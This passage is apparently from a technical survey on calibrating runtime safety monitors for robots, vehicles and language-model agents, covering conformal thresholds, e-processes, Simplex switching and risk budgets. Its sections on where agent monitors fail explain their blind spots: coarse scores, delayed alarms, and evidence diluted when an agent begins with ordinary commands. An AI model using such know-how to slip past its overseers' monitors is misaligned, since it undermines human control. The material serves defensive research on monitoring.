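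$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}+\eta-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the buffer starts at 1 and the safe level is 2, the second term is $11/T$, so the average is at most 16% after 100 runs and 6.1% after 1,000. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) gives a version for systems in which caution takes several steps to work, with a correspondingly larger second term.

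This method handles interventions better than split conformal prediction does. It uses only the outcome of the decision the monitor actually made, so a run that ended in safe braking counts as a loss of 0, and nobody has to work out what would have happened without the braking. However, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ exists only if the fallback is safe.

*Conformal Decision Theory* tested the method in simulations of robot navigation, manufacturing and stock trading. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied it to language-model agents and found violation rates close to the chosen limits on two benchmarks.

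The limit on the average violation rate allows violations to come in clusters. After 950 clean runs, the buffer in the car example has fallen by 4.75. If conditions then change, it takes 50 violations in a row to return the buffer to its starting value, and the average violation rate over all 1,000 runs is still exactly 5%. The designer can reduce this risk without weakening the bound by keeping the buffer from falling below zero. Even then, it could take 22 violations in a row for the buffer to rise from zero to the safe level.

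The method also keeps relaxing the monitor until a loss occurs, so it suits small, frequent losses better than rare disasters. If only an emptied archive counted as a loss, the method could calibrate the file agent's monitor only by letting archives be emptied. The designer can instead count near misses, such as any run in which the agent proposes to delete a file outside its folder, even if a path check blocks the command. The method can then calibrate the monitor on harmless events, but the guarantee covers only those events and not a script that gets past the path check.

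## How can a monitor check every step without accumulating errors?

False alarms build up over a run, just as missed detections do over retries, because every check is another chance to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after 5 steps, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20, as Gao calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). Mistakes on a real run are rarely independent, because the same harmless link may trigger a false alarm every time it appears. Depending on how much the mistakes overlap, 20 checks could produce a false alarm in 5% to 100% of safe runs.

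Standard statistical tests accumulate errors when repeated on a stream of data. *Who Drifted* (2026) looked for changes in evaluation systems that use a language model as a judge. A rolling test on recent results raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking did so on 3%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate among the steps. To keep the total for 20 checks at or below 5%, each check gets 0.25%. This limit holds even if errors at different steps tend to occur together. But a conformal threshold for a 0.25% error rate needs at least 399 calibration runs, compared with 19 for 5%. The designer also has to know the number of steps beforehand, and with language-model agents that number varies from run to run. A designer can instead calibrate on the worst score from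 each past run, or combine the evidence from all steps into one running total.

### Calibrating on the worst score

A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm somewhere in a run exactly when the run's highest risk score is above the threshold. The designer can therefore reduce each safe calibration run $i$ to one number,

$$W_i = \max_t s_{i,t},$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the risk score at step $t$. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) points out that only complete runs then have to be exchangeable, so an action may depend on everything earlier in the same run.

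*Conformal risk control* is one way to choose the threshold from these numbers. Let $A(\lambda)$ be the number of the $n$ runs with $W_i > \lambda$. The threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{A(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For yes-or-no errors such as false alarms, conformal risk control gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, that threshold is the 95th smallest $W_i$. Conformal risk control also handles losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a run's work discarded because of an alarm, as long as raising the threshold never increases the loss.

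The 5% is again an average over possible calibration sets. To get confidence $1-\delta$ that one particular threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use the binomial distribution. They let $a$ of the $n$ safe runs exceed the threshold, where $a$ is the largest number with

$$\sum_{j=0}^{a}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

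The left side is the chance that so few runs exceed a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is $\alpha$. With 99 runs and both rates at 5%, $a$ is 1, and the threshold moves up to the 98th smallest score. If the condition fails even for $a = 0$, no finite threshold qualifies. The designer therefore needs

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 59 safe runs when both rates are 5%. (The same calculation gave 299 clean runs for a violation probability of 1%.) With exactly 59 runs, the threshold is the highest score that any of them reached, and nothing guarantees that an unsafe run will score higher.

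The minimum is hard to meet for rare categories. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different kinds of data in an agent's tool calls. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, but a 1% limit needs about 300 examples. The paper therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk data, and its guarantee covers only the group as a whole.

Coarse scores can also make a monitor useless. *PrefixGuard* (2026) calibrated 48 monitors to a 10% false-alarm limit, and 25 of them never raised an alarm in testing. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that the alarm threshold had to be set above it to stay within the limit. A language model that gives most of its scores in round numbers could cause the same problem. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the scores separated failed runs from successful ones better, and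 one setting caught 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms.

### What counts as one run

If the software around an agent retries failed tasks, one task can contain several runs, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Whoever reviews the alarms cares about the number of alarms per task, so the designer should take the highest score over all attempts at a task and count tasks instead of runs.

Gao did this for monitors that read *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions. The agent made ten attempts at each case, and the monitor had to predict which would carry out the attack. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor with the best AUROC, 0.92, caught no unsafe attempts in any of the 38 cases that had them. AUROC averages over all thresholds,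 including many that would stop far too many safe runs, so it can be high even when the monitor catches nothing at the few usable thresholds.

With a 10% limit, the two main activation-based monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao calculates that chance would produce an excess as large as the first monitor's only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Another test, on web tasks, had only 23 safe calibration units, but a 10% limit requires at least 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works well.

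Gao's monitors did better on two simpler tasks. With a 5% limit, they recognised 64% of high-stakes requests and predicted 72% of refusals. Gao also trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the monitor caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms.

### Accumulating evidence with an e-process

A threshold on the worst score ignores everything except the single most alarming step. Several mildly suspicious steps may together be stronger evidence than one very suspicious step. An *e-process* keeps a running measure $M_t$ of this evidence. It starts at 1, is never negative, and satisfies

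$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le 1 \quad\text{if the run is safe},$$

for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop looking. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe $M_t$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim under test, here that the run is safe. If the claim is true, no available bet makes money on average, so great wealth is evidence against it.

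*Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit on false alarms:

$$\Pr(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step} \mid \text{safe run}) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 20, and that this happens in a fraction $q$ of safe runs. The average wealth on stopping is then at least $20q$. Since this average can't be more than 1, $q$ is at most 5%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the monitor can check after every step.

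Now suppose a checker marks each of the file agent's commands as suspicious or ordinary. It marks 10% of commands as suspicious in safe runs and 40% in unsafe runs, independently at each step. Let $M_t$ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the marks so far in an unsafe run divided by their probability in a safe run. A suspicious command multiplies $M_t$ by $0.4/0.1 = 4$, and an ordinary one by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. In a safe run the average factor is

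$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac23 = 1,$$

so $M_t$ is an e-process. (Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of ratio, but adds a lower barrier at which it stops and accepts the agent.) A limit of 5% puts the alarm at 20.

| Command | Mark | $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspicious | 4 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2.7 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 10.7 |
| 4 | Suspicious | 42.7 |

The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth command. It stops at most 5% of safe runs, whatever their length, whereas a monitor that raised an alarm at the first suspicious mark would stop 88% of safe 20-command runs.

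This method delays alarms. Two suspicious commands raise the ratio only to 16, which is below the alarm threshold of 20, so the monitor can't raise an alarm before the third command. By then the archive may be empty. The delay is longer if the agent starts with ordinary commands. Ten of them lower the ratio to 0.017, after which it takes six suspicious commands in a row to reach 20.

### How E-valuator estimates the ratio

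Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real agent, so Sadhuka and colleagues built E-valuator to estimate the ratio from the scores that any existing program gives an agent's steps. E-valuator predicts whether the agent will get the right answer, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The designer collects past runs with their scores and outcomes, and splits them into two halves. On one half, E-valuator fits a separate logistic regression for each step $t$, which takes all the scores so far and estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If a share $\pi$ of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives the ratio:

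$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 80% of runs succeed and the current run has an estimated 50% chance of success, the ratio is $1 \times 4 = 4$. If the estimate drops to 10%, the ratio is $9 \times 4 = 36$.

Ville's inequality would set the alarm threshold at 20 to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but it applies only when the ratios are exact. In the file agent's example, suppose the checker marks 15% of commands in safe runs instead of the 10% the designer estimated. The average factor is then 1.17, and a safe run that goes on long enough has at least a 9% chance of setting off the alarm.

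E-valuator therefore takes its threshold from the other half of the data. It records the highest value of $\hat M_t$ in each successful run and applies the binomial rule to those values. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the estimated ratios are badly wrong, although the monitor will then catch fewer failures. To keep the average false-alarm rate at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4.5% and $\delta$ to 0.5%. By the formula for the minimum, the threshold alone then requires at least 116 successful runs. They found that a few hundred calibration runs in total worked well.

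### Does it beat a single threshold?

Two studies disagree on whether the extra machinery is worth having. Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4. They report that it caught at least as many failures as any other method that kept to its false-alarm limit. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a limit of 40%:

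| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Single calibrated threshold on the scores | 12% | 36% |

The single threshold did badly here, but it raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. On this dataset the scores came from a language model that wrote its probabilities as text, so many runs may have had the same worst score. If so, E-valuator's advantage could come partly from turning coarse scores into finer ones. The comparison doesn't show which method would catch more failures at the same actual false-alarm rate.

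In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They compared single thresholds, chosen by conformal risk control or the high-probability method, with two versions of E-valuator, one using the calibrated threshold and the other using $1/\alpha$. All the monitors received the same scores.

On the MATH dataset, which both studies used, the high-probability threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator, but fewer than conformal risk control. The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than E-valuator. The version with $1/\alpha$ caught the most at strict false-alarm limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on solutions by the small model Mistral-7B.

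Schirmer and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect harmful text. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for this task, the single thresholds did best and caught nearly all the harmful text. On a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, scored by the general safety model Llama Guard, the calibrated E-valuator caught the most, but less than 80%.

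The studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both show that the $1/\alpha$ rule is unsafe with estimated ratios, since Sadhuka and colleagues' variant of it exceeded its limit on four of six datasets. The results on harmful text also suggest that adding up scores across steps helps little when one step's score already separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Sadhuka and colleagues' scores were fairly weak, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70, which may be why E-valuator improved on them so much.

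The conflict over speed may arise partly because Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures that a monitor caught. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 failures, all halfway through the run. Another catches the same 50 at the same time and 30 more at the end. The second monitor's average delay is 69% of the run instead of 50%, although it is no slower than the first on any run. The share of all unsafe runs caught before the damage is a more useful measure for a safety monitor.

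Stopping runs early saves computation, but on MATH, E-valuator did only slightly better than skipping problems at random would have. It kept 86% of Claude Sonnet 4's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The other methods did worse than random skipping because they needed more than 98% of the tokens for accuracy similar to E-valuator's.

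A good score matters more than the choice between these methods. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which the generating model provides with almost no extra computation. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. Raising alarms at random on 30% of runs would catch 30% of wrong solutions.

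A single calibrated threshold is a sensible starting point for a new agent because it needs no extra model and is easy to check. E-valuator is worth trying when the scores are weak and the runs are long enough for evidence to build up.

### Limiting missed detections

Both studies concentrate on false alarms. For the file agent, the limit on missed detections matters most, because an unnecessary halt wastes a few minutes while a missed detection means losing an archive.

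As with the robot and the bottle of rice, such a limit requires calibration on unsafe runs, here using the highest score from each run. Schirmer and colleagues did this on MATH and kept missed detections within the chosen limits, but strict limits produced many false alarms. When the error does damage, the designer should use the highest score from before the violation, because otherwise an alarm after the deletion counts as a success. To keep missed detections to at most 5% with 95% confidence, the high-probability version needs 59 unsafe runs. The file agent would need about 1,970 runs on test copies to produce that many.

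Some monitors have to recognise every dangerous moment in a run. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets the monitor's threshold using the dangerous moment that is hardest to recognise in each calibration run. The monitor then catches every dangerous moment in a new run with the chosen probability.

Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator can control only false alarms, but a user can make it control missed detections instead by swapping the two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. The monitor then assumes that the run is unsafe and collects evidence that it is safe. In the file agent's example, an ordinary command multiplies the new ratio by 1.5 and a suspicious one divides it by 4. Eight ordinary commands in a row take the ratio past 20, and the monitor clears the run. At most 5% of unsafe runs are ever cleared.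 Until it clears a run, the monitor has to treat the agent as unsafe, for instance by letting it read files but not delete them.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to written reasoning. Its method scores each step, keeps the steps before the first score above a threshold, and sends the rest for review or repair. It calibrates the threshold so that the kept steps contain an error in at most a chosen share of cases. With a 5% limit, it kept 82% of the steps on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78% for a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions. The method could also be applied to an agent's log, but only for actions that someone can still undo.

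Testing many versions of a monitor is like checking repeatedly, since one version may pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a prompt that blocks attacks and lets through as many harmless requests as possible. It divides the permitted error among the candidate prompts, so certifying a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes at least 597 test attacks with 20 candidates, compared with 299 for a single prompt.

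### Testing a safety certificate during operation

An e-process can also test whether a safety argument still fits the system. One such argument uses a *barrier certificate*, which for a random system is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the current value of $B$, so from a state where $B$ is 0.05, it is at most 5%.

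Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, study certificates that a computer learned from data, which may be wrong from the start or become wrong when conditions change. After each step, their monitor computes the change $\delta_{t+1}$ in $B$ and updates its evidence:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1+\lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier changes in $B$. It is larger when $B$ has recently been rising and zero when $B$ has been falling, so a quiet period doesn't reduce the evidence already gathered. In simulations with valid certificates and a 5% limit, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

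Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model. They added faults in 180 runs, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand, and locked the arm whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The share of unsafe runs fell from 46.1% to 10.6%, while the share that completed the task fell only from 6.7% to 5.6%. The alarm threshold started low and rose during each run, which loosened the guaranteed false-alarm limit from 10% to about 27%. With the usual constant threshold, 22.2% of runs were still unsafe. In many of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

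An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate is no longer reliable, but it doesn't predict an accident. In one simulated system, 47% of runs set off an alarm and none became unsafe. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so a 5% limit could mean 50 false alarms in 1,000 safe runs. Cao and colleagues explain that a designer can limit the total by halving the permitted error with each new run. By the tenth run, however, the evidence would have to reach about 20,000 instead of 20 to set off an alarm.

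Kurečka and colleagues use the same betting idea to test a model of the system, such as a learned Markov chain. In their example, the model says that a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. If the model is right, a bet that multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure can't increase that wealth on average. If wind raises the success rate to 95%, the wealth grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 after about 67 moves. ProbGuard's chains don't change after deployment, so a test like this could show the designer when they are out of date.

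### Dividing a risk budget

Errors accumulate across components as well as across steps. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. If each of $K$ stages is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, the whole run could contain an error with probability up to $K\alpha$. With three stages that each have 95% coverage, coverage for the whole run could be as low as 85%. A designer who can recalibrate all the stages together can again use the worst score across them. Otherwise the designer has to divide the permitted error among the stages.

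Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this kind of accounting for guardrails. One layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions, another checks that the surroundings are ones the system is certified for, and a third enforces physical limits during movement. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

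$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If three layers each work with 99% probability, all three work together with at least 97% probability. To reach 99% overall, the designer must keep the layers' failure probabilities to a total of 1%. The designer could allow 0.1% for each of two layers and 0.8% for the one that is hardest to improve.

Shared mistakes lower the total risk here, whereas they raise it in a panel of monitors. Each layer covers a different danger, so a run is unsafe if any layer fails. If all three layers fail on the same 2% of runs, the total risk is 2%, but if they fail on separate runs, it is 6%. The simple bound of 6% is valid in both cases but too pessimistic when the failures overlap.

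Correcting for the overlap is easy to get wrong. Bensalem and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. In this example, it would add $3 \times 2\%$ to 94% and guarantee 100% safety, although 2% of runs are unsafe. Li proves that this correction is invalid for three or more layers. The valid version adds back only enough pairs to link all the layers without forming a loop. Three layers need two pairs, so the bound becomes $94\% + 2 \times 2\% = 98\%$, which is correct.

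Measuring the overlap also takes data. When Li audited whole runs of the two-stage agent, a large enough sample gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the sum of the stages' limits, but a small sample gave a looser one. A certified limit can also be far from actual performance. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), the smallest risk budget the method could certify on a general-knowledge test was 35%, although the measured risk was about 15% to 17% at the budgets where it could be compared with another method.

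A budget can also change during a run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that subtracts each step's safety cost from the budget and checks whether the risk of a bad outcome still fits in what remains. Suppose the file agent has a budget of 0.3. It opens an unfamiliar link and then runs a script, with estimated safety costs of 0.1 and 0.15. Either action would pass a per-step threshold of 0.3, but together they leave only 0.05, so the monitor would stop a third action with a similar safety cost.

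If every step uses some of the budget, a long enough harmless run will use up any fixed budget, and the false-alarm rate will again grow with the length of the run. The designer can prevent this by calibrating the budget on the total amount that each past safe run used, instead of on its worst score $W_i$.

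## When should a monitor near a safety limit switch to the fallback?

A monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe, and the last chance to do so can pass before anything looks wrong. Whether the monitor should switch earlier or gather more evidence first depends on what is near its limit.

| What is near its limit | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
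| The safety margin | A car at speed 4 is 8 units from a wall | Switching earlier |
| The risk estimate | 1 of 20 simulated continuations is unsafe, and the limit is 10% | More simulations |
| The monitor's score | A language model gives 0.29, and the threshold is 0.30 | A better monitor |

These quantities can indicate different levels of danger. When the file agent has entered the archive but deleted nothing, its margin is still +1, but its risk is already 0.5. A monitor that has read the outdated note about the archive may assign a score of 0.05.

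### Switching while recovery is possible

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. An action is recoverable if the system will still be in a recoverable state one time step later. A Simplex switch must reject any action that isn't recoverable.

The traditional design needs a fallback proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement and instead checks the fallback's plan at every step. The main controller proposes one command, and a second, unverified controller adds more commands to make a plan, such as "hold the speed for one unit of time, then brake to a stop". The switch simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout and could then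 safely repeat the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the switch rejects the plan or can't finish the check in time, the system continues with the stored plan.

Suppose the car is travelling at speed 4, 13 units from the wall, and the main controller outputs a command to hold that speed. One unit of time later the car will be 9 units away and will need 8 to stop, so the switch accepts the command. At 9 units, the main controller outputs the same command. That would leave only 5 units, so the switch rejects it. The car brakes according to the stored plan and stops 1 unit from the wall.

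The system always has a safe plan available if it started with one and the check is correct, even if neither controller is correct. When neural networks steered a group of simulated aircraft across a circle without the switch, two aircraft collided. With the switch, all 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

As in the original Simplex design, randomness in the main controller doesn't affect this guarantee. But the plan has to be safe against every disturbance in the model, which may be impossible when the surroundings are random. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, for example, there is no strongest gust, so no plan is safe against all of them. The designer then has to choose a limit that gusts rarely exceed, and the guarantee holds only while they stay below it.

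Simulating whole plans can take too long for a fast system. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace the simulation with a formula. They use a barrier function $h(x)$ that is positive only in recoverable states. For a proposed action $u$, the switch predicts the value $\hat h$ one step ahead and subtracts $\lambda$, the largest error the prediction can have. It hands over to the fallback if

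$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0.$$

The error limit $\lambda$ is valid only within certain operating bounds, so the switch also hands control to the fallback if the system could cross one of those bounds during the next step. For the car, $h = 2d - v^2$, and holding speed 4 for one unit of time lowers $h$ by 8. At 13 units from the wall, $h$ would fall from 10 to 2, so the car continues. At 9 units, $h$ would fall from 2 to −6, so the car brakes, as before.

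Damare and colleagues tested the formula on a solar inverter in a simulated local power grid, where the voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. When a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched to the fallback, on average, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation would have happened. In ordinary runs with a trained neural controller, it never switched.

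If the designer underestimates the region from which the fallback can recover, the monitor will switch too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The fallback can recover from farther off course on some bends than on others, so a region that is valid on every bend is small. The method computes a region for each range of curvature in advance, and the monitor combines only the regions for bends the robot could meet while recovering. The method also uses several fallback controllers, and the main controller may continue as long as any one of them could recover the robot. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

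### Allowing for delay and noise

At speed 4, the car can stop within 8 units only if the brakes go on at once. If the monitor checks every half unit of time, the car may travel another 2 units first, so the monitor has to switch at a distance of 10. Now suppose the distance reading can be wrong by 0.5 and the speed reading by 0.2. A car that appears to be travelling at 4 may be travelling at 4.2, and it may be half a unit closer to the wall than it appears. With readings $\hat d$ and $\hat v$, largest errors $e_d$ and $e_v$, and a delay of $\tau$, the monitor should switch when

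$$\hat d - e_d \le \frac{(\hat v+e_v)^2}{2} + \tau(\hat v+e_v).$$

Here that means switching at a measured distance of 11.42 instead of 8.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work out such a distance for a drone that has to sidestep another one flying towards it. The drones must stay at least $D$ apart, neither flies faster than $V$, and the sidestep has a sideways acceleration of $A$. The main controller may continue while the gap is larger than

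$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

The square root is the time the sidestep takes, and $2V$ is the fastest speed at which the gap can close. With $D$ at 50 metres, $V$ at 10 metres per second and $A$ at 4 metres per second squared, the sidestep takes 5 seconds. A monitor with no delay can wait until the gap is 150 metres, and every half-second between checks adds 10 metres. (The paper's formula for one drone following another seems to contain a misprint, since a longer delay there permits a shorter distance.)

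The worst-case approach also works when the monitor can't measure the whole state. In *Safety Control of Uncertain MIMO Systems Using Dynamic Output Feedback Barrier Pairs*, He and Tanaka (2023) use a barrier function that rises as the system gets closer to danger. They calculate the highest value it could have, given the readings and known limits on the noise and the model's errors, and use that value instead of the best estimate to decide when to switch.

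When the noise has no firm limit, the monitor needs a range that contains the true state with a stated probability. That probability must apply to all the quantities in the state together. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that 13 independent 95% intervals contain all 13 true values only 51% of the time.

No allowance for noise can make a monitor both safe and useful if a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same readings. Suppose an action is safe in one state but not in the other. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor permits it in the unsafe state and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses it in the safe state. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the readings in the two states. The monitor decides from the readings alone, so its probability of permitting the action can differ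 by at most $\delta$ between the states. That probability is $1-\beta$ in the safe state and $\alpha$ in the unsafe one, which gives Wan and colleagues' result:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If icy and dry roads look identical to the car's monitor, $\delta$ is 0. A monitor that lets only 5% of dangerous icy runs continue must also stop at least 95% of the dry ones. For the robot with the opaque bottle, the two error rates added up to 96% with only a camera. Adding the touch sensor lowered the total to 54%, which changing the threshold could not have done.

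Wan and colleagues describe three ways to deal with states that look alike. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as driving at speed 3, where the car can stop in 9 units even on ice. If no action is safe in both, the monitor has to use the fallback.

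### Two rules for a risk near its limit

For a language-model agent, the monitor usually has an estimate of risk instead of a physical margin. One way to set the threshold is to minimise the expected cost. Suppose continuing leads to a harm of cost $H$ with probability $p$, and switching costs $c$ but avoids the harm. Continuing costs $pH$ on average, so the monitor should switch when

$$p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

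If the fallback itself leads to the harm with probability $q$, the threshold rises to $q + c/H$.

Suppose halting the file agent takes up 30 minutes of someone's time, and restoring the archive from a backup takes 5 hours. The threshold is then 10%. If there is no backup and rebuilding the archive would take 500 hours, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

When $p$ is uncertain, only its mean affects the decision whether to switch. A known 5% risk has the same expected loss as a risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 10%.

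Alternatively, the monitor can follow a confidence requirement and switch unless the evidence shows that the risk is below a limit. In practice, it switches when the upper end of a confidence interval for the risk is above the limit. To compare the two rules, suppose the monitor simulates continuations of the current run on copies of the store, with a limit of 10% and the costs above. The intervals are Clopper-Pearson, and the means assume that every value of the risk was equally likely before the simulations.

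| | 1 unsafe continuation in 20 | 10 unsafe continuations in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 5% | 5% |
| 95% interval | 0.1% to 24.9% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| Mean risk | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Expected-cost rule | Continue | Continue |
| Confidence rule | Switch | Continue |
| Most that further evidence could save, on average | 6 minutes | 1 second |

The last row shows when the width of the interval matters to the expected-cost rule. After 1 unsafe continuation in 20, there is a 36% chance that the true risk is above 10%, in which case the monitor should switch. Learning the exact risk would therefore save about 6 minutes on average. After 10 unsafe continuations in 200, that chance is less than 1%, so learning the exact risk would save almost no time. If a continuation takes 20 seconds, running another 180 in sequence would take an hour, far more than they could save. Running them in parallel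 might take only 20 seconds and would probably be worthwhile.

The confidence rule can be very cautious when data are scarce. Twenty clean continuations still leave an upper bound of 16.8%, and it takes 36 clean ones to get below 10%. A monitor with time for only 20 would therefore switch even if all 20 were clean. Even with 200 continuations, the rule would have about a 30% chance of stopping an agent whose true risk is 5%.

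The expected-cost rule suits frequent, moderate harms that a designer can assign a cost to, but its result depends heavily on the starting assumption when there are few simulations. The confidence rule needs neither that assumption nor a cost for the harm, so it is better when an organisation has to show that it kept within a limit. Neither rule corrects for differences between the copied store and the real one.

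The choice also depends on what happens while the monitor gathers evidence. The file agent's next command can wait, so the monitor can hold it, run more continuations and then decide. If the command could do permanent damage, holding it to run more continuations is usually best after a result like 1 in 20. If someone could easily undo the damage, $H$ is small, and the agent may as well continue.

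A moving car gets closer to the wall while the monitor computes, so the delay $\tau$ has to include the computing time, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback further from the wall. If the evidence is still unclear when time runs out, the monitor should switch when the harm would be permanent and otherwise follow the expected-cost rule.

If a monitor decides after each continuation whether to run another, it should use a sequential test, such as Wald's with its indifference region, instead of these intervals.

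### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

If a system stays close to a single threshold, noise can make the monitor switch back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter threshold for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. In *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022), the safe controller takes over when a danger score reaches an upper threshold and returns control only when the score falls below a lower one. According to *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018), the gap between the two thresholds affects how often the system switches when it is at the limit.

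Suppose an agent's true risk score stays at 0.30, and each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a single threshold of 0.30, the monitor switches controllers about 50 times in 100 steps. If it switches to the fallback at 0.30 but returns to the main controller only below 0.20, it switches about 4 times, but the fallback is in control 96% of the time instead of 50%. The fallback stays in control for less time when it moves the system away from danger, because the score then soon falls below 0.20.

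Another remedy is a minimum time between switches. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, describes both methods and notes that they can be combined. A safety monitor should enforce the minimum time only while the fallback is running, since otherwise it couldn't switch back if a danger appeared just after the main controller returned. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses a variant in which the main controller returns only after the risk has been acceptable for $T$ seconds. A new danger during that time restarts the wait.

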